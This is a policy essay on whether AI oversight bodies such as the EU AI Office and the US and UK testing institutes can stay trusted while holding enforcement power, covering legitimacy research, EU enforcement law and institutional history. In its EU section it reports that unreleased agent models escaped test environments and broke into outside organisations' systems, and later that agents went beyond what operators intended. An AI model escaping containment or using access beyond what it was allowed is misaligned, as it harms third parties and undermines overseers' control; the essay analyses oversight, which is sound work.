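# Can AI oversight bodies stay trusted while holding real enforcement power?

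## What AI oversight bodies do, and what it means to trust them

An AI oversight body is an outside organisation that checks AI developers or their systems. Some are government bodies, such as the European Union's AI Office and the testing institutes of the United States and Britain. Others are private companies and non-profits. Much of their work concerns frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

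In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into government data and leaked users' information, and demands for outside checks grew. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) object in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that companies are signing agreements with evaluators before anyone has settled what access, funding and authority those evaluators should have.

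An AI oversight body needs people to believe its reports and companies to act on them. Legal force helps get companies to act, but it may make people less likely to believe the reports, because a body with legal force makes enemies and becomes worth capturing. (A captured body serves the firms, politicians or movement it should be independent of.) If the body has no legal force, companies can ignore it or shut it out.

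### The ladder of powers

Oversight bodies differ most in what they can make a company do. From weakest to strongest, their powers run roughly like this:

1. Test by invitation. The company decides who comes in and on what terms. In September 2026, Kalkar and colleagues report, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take in "embedded" evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's.
2. Publish. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a panel that would read AI companies' answers about who holds control and say whether the answers hold up.
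3. Compel information. An Illinois law of July 2026 obliges large frontier developers to undergo a yearly outside audit from 2028.
4. Order changes. Under the EU's AI Act the European Commission, the EU's executive, can tell the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk.
5. Fine. The same Act lets the Commission fine providers.
6. Restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can also keep a general-purpose model off the EU market.

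Enforcement power is legal authority over a company, starting with the power to make it hand over information. A government licence does not by itself give an oversight body this power. For example, California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI systems against set criteria, but the law does not require developers to use one.

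Oversight powers can be split between organisations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favours having private auditors examine the companies while governments set standards and punish violations. The auditor in such a scheme is a verifier, which means it establishes facts about a system or a company's claims for somebody else to act on.

### Trust, legitimacy and compliance

Trust is the expectation that a body will be competent, honest and fair. Legitimacy is the belief that it has the right to decide, and people who hold that belief accept decisions they dislike. Compliance is doing what the body says, for whatever reason. A developer might think a team of testers is the best in the field and still deny that they have the right to delay a launch. It might accept a regulator's right to decide but doubt that the regulator's staff understand the model. Or it might obey a regulator it considers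 both incompetent and illegitimate, to avoid a fine.

Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, a guide to research on why people follow public health law, define the terms differently, treating trust as one part of legitimacy and a felt obligation to obey as the other. Separating the two parts is useful for AI because a tester with no enforcement power mainly needs people to believe its findings, while a regulator that can withdraw a model also needs them to accept its authority to make that decision.

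An oversight body that relied on fear alone would have to keep monitoring developers to make them comply. Tyler and Mentovich write that threats suppress behaviour while the authority is watching, but tend to stop working when it isn't. They also cite studies in which threats "crowded out" people's own willingness to follow a rule, so that surveillance created the need for more surveillance. An AI oversight body could not easily do this monitoring, because frontier developers hold most of the data, logs and model access that an evaluation needs.

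This psychology may not apply well to companies, because nearly all of it concerns individuals. Tyler and Mentovich themselves think threats probably work better on food producers than on people choosing what to eat, and AI developers look much more like the food producers.

### Why people accept decisions they dislike

In *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975), the political scientist David Easton defended his distinction between two kinds of support for an institution. Specific support is approval of an institution's recent decisions, so a body with only this kind has to keep pleasing somebody important. Diffuse support lasts longer and does not depend on agreeing with the latest decision, so an institution can rely on it when it has to do something unpopular.

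The two are hard to tell apart in a survey. The political scientists Citrin and Elkins, quoted in Easton's notes, found that measures of political trust were "strongly colored by evaluations of incumbent authorities". American opinion on AI shows the same pattern. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares the shares of adults with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. In 2024, under President Biden, the share was 54% among Democrats and 70% among Republicans. By February 2026, under President Trump, it was 74% among Democrats and 61% among Republicans. The national figure rose only from 62% to 67%. Some of the change among Democrats may reflect a more negative view of the whole industry, since their doubts about AI companies also grew, but by only 6 points, compared with 20 for the government. Support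 therefore seems to depend on who governs, and support for an oversight body under a president's direct control probably would too.

The psychologist Tom Tyler has studied another source of acceptance. His theory of procedural justice holds that people will accept losing when they think the process was fair. Fairness here has four elements:

- voice, a chance to speak before the decision
- neutrality, which means consistent rules, applied to facts and explained
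- respect
- trust in the decision-maker's motives

In one study that Tyler and Mentovich describe, about 30% of people who had called the police for help said the problem went unsolved. Their opinion of the police depended mainly on how officers had handled the request. In his best-known survey, Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents, and 804 of them again a year later. He asked those who had dealt with the police to rate how fair the procedure was, from "very fair" to "very unfair". Someone could ask an AI company's staff much the same question after an evaluation. The oversight body could earn good ratings with fairly little effort by letting the developer respond to a draft finding, running the same tests on every company and giving reasons.

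Jackson (2018), in *Norms, Normativity and the Legitimacy of Justice Institutions*, reviewed the international evidence and found that procedural justice was the strongest predictor of police legitimacy in most countries, but that other public concerns outweighed it in some contexts. People also seem to care less about how an outsider treats them. In an experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, disrespect lowered students' self-esteem when the experimenter wore a Berkeley sweater, but not when it was a Stanford sweater. If that carries over to regulators, which is far from certain, an American company may give a European regulator less credit for fair dealing than it would give an American one. Testers whom officials see as members of a rival camp may have the same problem.

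### Input, throughput and output

Scholars of the European Union distinguish three things an institution can offer in return for acceptance. Fritz Scharpf split democratic legitimacy into input, which is government by the people through elections and participation, and output, which is government for the people through policies that work. Vivien Schmidt's 2013 paper *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* added throughput, the quality of the process between the two, judged by whether it is effective, accountable, transparent and open to those with a stake in it. For an AI oversight body, input would include a legislature's vote to create it and a public say in which risks it checks. Throughput would be how it tests and makes decisions, and output would be AI systems that do less harm.

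Good results can partly make up for a lack of public participation, and participation can partly make up for mediocre results. Schmidt argues that good process, or throughput, will not persuade the public to overlook bad results or its own exclusion, but that a biased, corrupt or incompetent process discredits both the results and the participation.

This is hard to reconcile with Tyler's view that fair process counts for a lot, but the two are probably describing different situations. Much of Tyler's evidence comes from individuals' own dealings with the police or a court, while Schmidt is concerned with an institution's standing among a whole public. If an oversight body gave every company a courteous hearing but then approved a model that caused a disaster, its courtesy would do little to protect its standing with the public.

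Output is also the hardest of the three for an AI oversight body to show, because nobody can point to an accident that didn't happen. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, think process is especially important where results are indeterminate in the short term, as they largely are in AI safety testing. They also warn against treating the criteria as a checklist, because the criteria can conflict. For instance, consulting widely can mean consulting too many businesses.

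### Whose trust

Most Americans support AI oversight but have barely formed a view of who should do it. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July poll of 1,690 adults, found that 89% backed independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and 80% backed federal authority to block a risky one. Gallup found in 2025 that 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests. But when Verasight asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose the company and 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion. The large majorities are therefore not evidence of diffuse support for any existing body.

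Developers have other worries, including protecting their secrets, delays and whether the evaluator is too friendly with a competitor. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that industry sceptics think Anthropic's competitors would reject METR, a non-profit evaluator, because of its ties to Anthropic. METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Curi also found that some White House officials considered the existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies, and Olson notes that the White House adviser David Sacks has dismissed the whole push for oversight as an attempt at "regulatory capture".

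Courts apply a narrower test, which even a very popular fine can fail. A judge checks whether the body stayed within its mandate (the legal statement of what it must, may and may not do), heard the company's side and gave reasons.

Finally, foreign governments have to decide whether to rely on another country's findings, and they answer to publics with their own views about whom to trust. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that across 25 countries, a median of 53% of adults trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Only 13% of Americans trusted China to do so. Opinion also splits within countries. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States on AI, compared with 15% of those on the left.

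### How power can cost credibility

An oversight body's decisions give the losing side a reason to turn against it, such as a company whose launch was delayed or customers who lost a model they liked. Surveys before and after a contested decision should apply Easton's distinction by asking the losing side separately about the decision and about the body's right to make it. If only approval of the decision falls, the damage is probably temporary. If belief in the body's right to decide also falls and stays down, the body has lost legitimacy by using its power. Refusals to comply and campaigns to strip the body of its powers would also be signs of lost legitimacy.

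Authority also attracts people who want to use it. Kalkar and colleagues warn of capture by industry and by ideology. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, worries that the White House would control a regulator, and prefers independent standard-setting and auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly argues that using private auditors would make politically motivated investigations less likely, because authority would be spread among many parties. The auditors would still depend on whoever pays them.

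Accusations of capture are weak evidence, because people who lose a decision make them whether or not they are true. Stronger evidence would be similar findings leading to different penalties depending on a company's political friends, or decisions changing with a new appointee while the test results stayed the same. If enforcement power causes capture, lobbying and partisan appointments should also increase after the body gains that power.

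People also show less to an inspector they fear. Engineers stop volunteering near-misses, and lawyers review every answer before the company sends it. The sign of this is a drop in voluntary reports after the first fines, while the number of incidents revealed by journalists, victims or outside researchers holds steady. Without that second count, fewer reports might just mean fewer incidents.

However, enforcement power can also make a regulator more credible. Hilary Sutcliffe argues in Carnegie Council's *If “trust is a must,” three practical things that AI regulators need* (2022) that citizens trust regulators most when they can see them penalise organisations and publish breaches. Her evidence comes from an initiative she directs and concerns only the public. A fine that damages relations with a developer may well raise the regulator's standing with everyone else.

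### How weakness can cost credibility

An oversight body without enforcement power can produce findings that have no consequences. One way to check is to see whether companies change or delay a model after a bad report, or release it as planned. This undercounts the body's influence if developers fix problems beforehand because they know testers are coming, so the record of earlier, untested releases matters too. *Who Can Say No?* argues that a body can matter without force. One of its precedents is Lagrådet, the Swedish council of senior judges who say publicly whether a proposed law is legally sound before parliament votes. The proposed AI panel could not stop a company either, but it would let the public see that the company had gone ahead without an answer. Whether that is enough presumably depends on whether customers, investors or voters care.

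Weak bodies also depend on goodwill for access. Where evaluation is voluntary, frontier developers largely control what evaluators test, who does the testing and what the public learns, as Kalkar and colleagues describe. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, told Curi that he welcomed what companies were disclosing but did not think goodwill was enough. If this dependence is doing damage, we would expect companies to reduce access after a critical report or drop their harsher evaluators. Evaluators may also soften findings to get invited back, which would be hard to detect without comparing drafts with the published versions.

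An evaluator may see too little because people fear punishment for what they disclose, or because it depends on their goodwill to share information. A new legal power to compel information should let the evaluator see more if the problem is dependence on goodwill, but less if the problem is fear. Both effects could occur with different kinds of information, since the evaluator could demand logs and test results that already exist but could not easily make an engineer mention a worry that nobody asked about.

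## The EU AI Office and its first use of enforcement powers

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranks the Office's legal powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. They took effect only on 2 August 2026, so there is little record to judge. But the Office already has to decide what to do about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents got into other organisations' computer systems.

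### Inside the Commission

The Office is part of DG CNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy, and is not an independent agency. Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, an annotated copy of the law, includes the Act's definition of the Office as "the Commission's function" of supervising AI. Under that definition, every mention of the Office in the Act means the Commission. The Office's staff prepare a case, and the Commission makes the binding decisions.

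The Commission is a political body. National governments nominate its 27 members and the European Parliament votes on them. Besides enforcing EU law, they propose new laws, promote European industry and negotiate trade deals. The Office has a mixed mission too, because it was founded partly to support AI systems that make the EU more competitive, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Robust governance for the AI Act* (2024). It can punish providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce many of the Act's other rules. Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) calls this arrangement a hybrid.

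Lawmakers could have set up enforcement differently. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) compared enforcement inside the Commission, enforcement by an agency at arm's length, and a mixture of the two, which they preferred. They also saw advantages in turning the Office into an agency with its own legal identity, like the EU's food safety authority, because it would be freer of the Commission's political agenda and could issue binding decisions itself. Secrecy worried them too. The Commission can withhold documents to protect commercial interests, and if outsiders cannot see what the Office contributed to a decision, a company will find it harder to appeal.

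However, EU case law limits how much discretion an agency can have. This limit, known as the Meroni doctrine, comes from a 1958 judgment about a levy on scrap metal. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two outside bodies run the levy, and an Italian steel company called Meroni challenged its bill. The Court of Justice sided with Meroni and held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks, which a court can check against set criteria, but not discretion so wide that it amounts to making policy. The treaties divide power between particular institutions, and delegating policy choices would shift responsibility to a body that the treaties did not assign it to.

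The Court relaxed the *Meroni* doctrine in 2014, when Britain challenged the EU securities regulator's power to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in an emergency. The Court upheld the power because the law set narrow conditions for using it and courts could review the result. An EU agency could therefore probably test AI models, and perhaps give orders under tightly written conditions. But deciding whether a risk is serious enough to withdraw a model from the EU market looks much more like the discretion that *Meroni* reserves for the Commission. The EU already handles this limit for medicines by having the European Medicines Agency's scientists assess a new drug and the Commission formally authorise it.

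### From a question to a fine

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models begin with requests for information. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, it may demand the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

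If a company's answers are not enough, the Office may evaluate the model itself. *Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, also allows an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Office must consult the AI Board, where the member states sit, but does not need its consent. It can use outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let the Commission ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the servers it runs on, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that the developer can't watch the testers. Embedded evaluators, by contrast, get comparable access only when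 a company agrees to it.

*Article 93* also lets the European Commission tell a provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The law calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. A provider can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

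The procedural rules also let the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens a case, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the provider broke the law. They don't describe a hearing beforehand. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act don't mention such interim orders, so a company subject to one might well argue that procedural rules cannot create this power.

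Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* gives four grounds, all of which require intent or negligence:

- breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models
- failing to answer an information request, or answering it wrongly
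- failing to carry out a corrective measure
- refusing access for an evaluation

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. It receives the documents cited in the findings, with other parties' secrets blacked out, and outside lawyers and experts whom it names can normally read the full file in confidence. It can also object that an expert evaluator isn't independent. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, and every Commission decision under the Act is subject to judicial review, according to the Act's preamble (*Recital 169*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya).

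This gives companies much of what Tyler calls voice and neutrality. But the Commission investigates the company, decides whether it broke the law and sets the fine, so a company that suspects bias gets no independent review until its case reaches the Court.

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical talks with companies as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where talks fail. The Office also has few people for long legal fights. In June 2026 it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Next Web reported that the unit that would use the new powers had 36 people in late July. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least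 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### The scientific panel

A panel of outside scientists gives the Office expertise it lacks and could make its choice of cases look less political. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), choosing at most three nationals of any one country. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. Most are academics, and the chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland.

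The panel's main power is the "qualified alert", a reasoned warning it can send the Office under Article 90 of the Act. It can do so when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is capable enough to fall under the stricter rules for systemic risk. An alert about a concrete risk is a ground for evaluating the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs for its work. The Commission may turn down an alert or a request for information. Even so, if a case began with an alert, the Commission could show that scientists were worried about the model before any politician complained about the company.

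The panel's independence is also open to question, because people who know how to test frontier models have often done so for the developers. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, a private evaluator that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. When the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model, it must take into account any contracts with the provider, or with other providers, over at least the previous 12 months. If it applied that test strictly, it would exclude some of the best-qualified people from a pool Christoph already considers small.

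### The first test

Events moved quickly once the powers were in force:

- **July 2026:** OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported a similar incident, in which one of its models gained access to three outside organisations.
- **2 August:** The Commission's enforcement powers took effect.
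- **9 October:** The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told its members that the first information requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, as Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports.
- **14 October:** Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.
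- **4 December:** Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a spokesperson's answer that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

That was still the position on 6 December. METR, the non-profit evaluator, has also investigated the OpenAI incident.

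The accounts of the requests differ slightly. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews tied them to the two incidents and reported that the Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Virkkunen described broader requests covering security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Both accounts may be right. In May, Christoph had recommended sending questions to every company that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, so that the requests would become routine. Asking all the leading developers the same questions also makes it harder for any of them to complain of being singled out.

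The Commission can already demand information, evaluate models and request corrective measures without opening a formal investigation. Opening one would mainly start the procedure that can end in a fine.

### Does the research exemption cover the incidents?

The companies' best defence is that the Act may not apply. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider puts it on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test.

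A Commission official replied anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why somebody ought to be responsible, but it does little to show that the Act's wording covers an escape. The exemption ends when a provider puts a model on the market or into service, and a laboratory has not put a virus on the market when the virus escapes.

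Article 2(8) also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, in order to gather data, and an accidental break-in does not easily fit that definition.

The Commission has a better argument in the duty to assess risk. Article 55 obliges providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memo from Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) notes that the code of practice, which both companies signed, applies this duty throughout a model's life, including development before release. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, even though the Act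 exempts research. On that theory, the offence is inadequate precautions, and the escape is evidence of it. But the theory works only if the Act covers the model, so it would be easier to apply to a model that the company later sold in the EU than to one it never released. A company could still reply that a voluntary code can't override an exemption in the law.

Pistillo also examines what happens when a company uses a model only internally. The Act counts supplying a system "for own use in the Union" as putting it into service, so if staff were already using the model for ordinary work, the testing phase had arguably ended. The preamble, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, partly supports this, since it exempts systems built solely for scientific research but not other systems that researchers use. One difficulty is that the use has to be in the EU, and American companies may do the work in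 America. Another is that the Act applies the phrase "putting into service" to AI systems, whereas for general-purpose models it refers only to placing them on the market.

The two companies may not be in the same legal position. OpenAI described its models as unreleased. If Anthropic's model was already on sale in the EU at the time of the incident, an exemption for testing before release would protect it much less. Only the Court of Justice can settle these questions with authority, unless lawmakers amend the Act first. MLex reports that some were already discussing this in September.

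### Pressure from Washington

Both companies are American, and the US government has threatened the EU over its technology rules before. In a post on 25 August 2025, President Trump threatened new tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory. A Commission spokesperson answered that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The US Trade Representative's office then threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, and named the French AI developer Mistral among them. The Commission replied that its rules apply equally to every company operating in the EU.

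These threats were about platforms and taxes, so they are only indirect evidence of what would follow an AI fine. But they do show a risk of placing the Office inside the Commission, because the commissioners who would approve a penalty against OpenAI also have to worry about tariffs on European cars, while an independent agency would not.

### Whether to open a case

The main argument for enforcement is that people expect an AI regulator to deal with incidents like these, in which outside organisations' systems were broken into. If the Commission did nothing, developers could reasonably conclude that the Office would rarely use its powers. Members of the scientific panel also warned Virkkunen that leading companies' security and safety practices are inadequate, and that many incidents may go unreported.

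A case can have an effect even if it doesn't end in a fine. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but he argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission using it. He offers no measurements of this, but it is plausible. Waiting for the law to become clearer is also a problem because the Court can't rule on the exemption until somebody challenges a Commission decision.

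The first argument for holding back is that the Office could lose in court. If the Court annulled the Office's first major fine because the Act did not cover the conduct, every developer could cite the ruling as precedent, and critics of EU regulation would have a good example of overreach. The Office's small staff would also have spent years on the case.

The other serious worry is that fines could discourage disclosure. The public knows about these incidents because OpenAI and Anthropic reported them. If the first companies to face a fine are ones that reported their own incidents, others may write less down and disclose less, and the Office would find it harder to learn about the next escape. The Act does require providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but a company that thinks the Act doesn't cover testing may also think it has no duty to report incidents that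 happen during testing. The Commission could reduce the effect by announcing in advance that it will treat prompt disclosure as a reason for a smaller fine.

A narrow case looks better than either a broad one or none. The Commission could examine whether the companies assessed the risks of models they sell in the EU, without relying on the claim that an escape amounts to a market launch. If the companies offered serious safeguards, it could make those binding without a fine. If either company gave incomplete answers to the October requests, the Commission would have a stronger legal basis for a penalty, because both have models on the EU market and must answer questions about their compliance.

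Holding back could also be defensible, but the Commission would have to publish its legal reasons. Otherwise outsiders could not tell whether it had dropped the case because of Article 2(8) or because of tariffs. If a similar incident occurred at a European developer such as Mistral and the Commission pursued only one of the two cases, its assurance that the rules apply equally to everyone would be hard to believe.

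## The US and UK testing institutes, which have no power to punish

The US and British governments each have an institute that tests frontier models, but neither can fine a developer or keep a model off the market. In theory this helps them stay trusted, because developers have less reason to fear them or try to capture them. Both institutes date from late 2023, began with nearly the same name and depend on companies for access. Their history gives some evidence on whether this works in practice.

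### Three names for the US centre

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute without an act of Congress, placing it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with the institute and follow the administration's testing guidelines, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

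Because no law established the institute, it was easy to change. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main contact in the federal government. He told it to concentrate on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to resist foreign regulation that would burden American companies. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

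The 2025 mission gave the centre a conflict of interest. If it published a damning report on an American model, foreign regulators could cite the report to support the rules that the centre was supposed to resist.

The US centre has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In April 2026 the administration fired its new director within days of his appointment. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has also served as acting director since. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. By then OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so at least one large developer was not hostile to it.

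### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a story in The Information that Reuters summarised in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor, and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions.

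The AP's account, from 8 November, is slightly different. Two former officials told the AP that the arrangement was informal and that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still work at the centre. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established his Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure "continued U.S. leadership".

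Critics told the AP that the centre might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Neither report gives an example of this. But an informal arrangement makes it harder to find out whether it has happened, because there may be no written instructions for Congress or a court to request, and outsiders can't compare a draft with a published report if the centre publishes nothing.

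The move could also help the centre, since a small office deep inside the Commerce Department is easy to overlook. Closer to the president, it might get more money and a quicker hearing when it finds something alarming. That would make it a better adviser to the government but do little for outsiders who need to rely on its findings, such as a foreign government or a voter who distrusts the president. The AP describes the centre as an independent division, but a commerce secretary shared its management with two White House officials just by inviting them. That should worry supporters of the federal bills that would have the Commerce Department license private verifiers.

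### The voluntary framework

Reuters reports that the centre plays a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before release. The framework is voluntary, and in early September the White House had still not published it. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right then wrote to ask for its release. The same month, after a series of incidents with AI agents, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under what the AP calls a voluntary safety pact. As of early November, his administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies were doing this.

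Voluntary promises work mainly because companies are embarrassed to be caught breaking them, so they work poorly if the public can't read them. Secrecy also makes it hard for a developer to know whether its competitors face the same tests. The government has a good reason to withhold some details, because publishing a hacking test would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. That reason doesn't apply to the names of participating companies, what they agreed to hand over, or what happens after a bad result.

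### The British institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. A ministerial statement that month gave it a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Its budget is around $80 million a year, judging by the AP's comparison, and it had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It is part of a government department and has no statutory powers, so ministers could presumably redirect or close it about as easily as Lutnick renamed the American institute.

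Companies voluntarily give the UK institute access to their models before and after release. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, according to a written answer to Parliament by the minister Kanishka Narayan (2025), *Artificial Intelligence*. In 2024 a committee of MPs worried that an institute without powers of compulsion might have trouble seeing models before release, as Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* recounts. Professional Security's *MPs on AI* quotes the committee's proposal that the government name any developer that refused to submit its models. In May 2026 the government told the Commons that the institute was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies, according to the debate record in Westminster Brief.

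The institute has been less forthcoming with Parliament. In July 2026 the Commons business committee asked to meet it for an inquiry into AI. The institute did not confirm the request for almost two months, then proposed a date during a recess. The committee's chair complained to the institute's director, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne (2026), *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The delay is a small failing, but it shows that no statute obliges the institute to explain itself to anyone except ministers.

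### A finding with weight but no legal force

The AI Security Institute's strongest recent finding is in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the institute built as a hacking test. It has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier networks, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run without human help, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had reported the first success by any model on a much easier test, an attack on a small and weakly defended network, only in April.

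The institute also cautions that it tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore measures the models' capabilities, and a customer using the public version would probably get much less help. The institute disclosed the setup error even though it made the models look more capable, which is a good sign in an evaluator.

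No law required anyone to act on this result, but *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, told organisations they must reassess their resilience now. The institute had consulted the agency when designing its harder tests, which may be why the agency took the result seriously so quickly.

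The institute has the prime minister's attention too. Its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November while arguing for an international agreement on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, so the letter probably reinforced a view he already held. An adviser with no legal power has this kind of influence only while the government wants to listen.

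Ministers also rely on the institute's measurements. Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a statement to Parliament in September, cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. It also listed the institute, OpenAI and Anthropic among those that had reported incidents in which agents went beyond what their operators intended. Evaluators run the same models as developers and can have the same accidents, so someone should check them too.

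### Whether to give the institute a statute

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of both houses of Parliament, called for an AI bill. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) points out that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop a release they consider too risky. The committee wants a single independent oversight body, set up by statute, that could write codes of practice, require transparency and punish wrongdoing. Its job would be much broader than the institute's, because the committee is concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy as well as dangerous capabilities.

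Two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called the institute's work "invaluable" but warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The ten gaps it lists in British law include the lack of a legal right to examine models and of a power to halt deployment. Speakers at an event in Parliament had also asked for the institute to be established in law, according to *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026).

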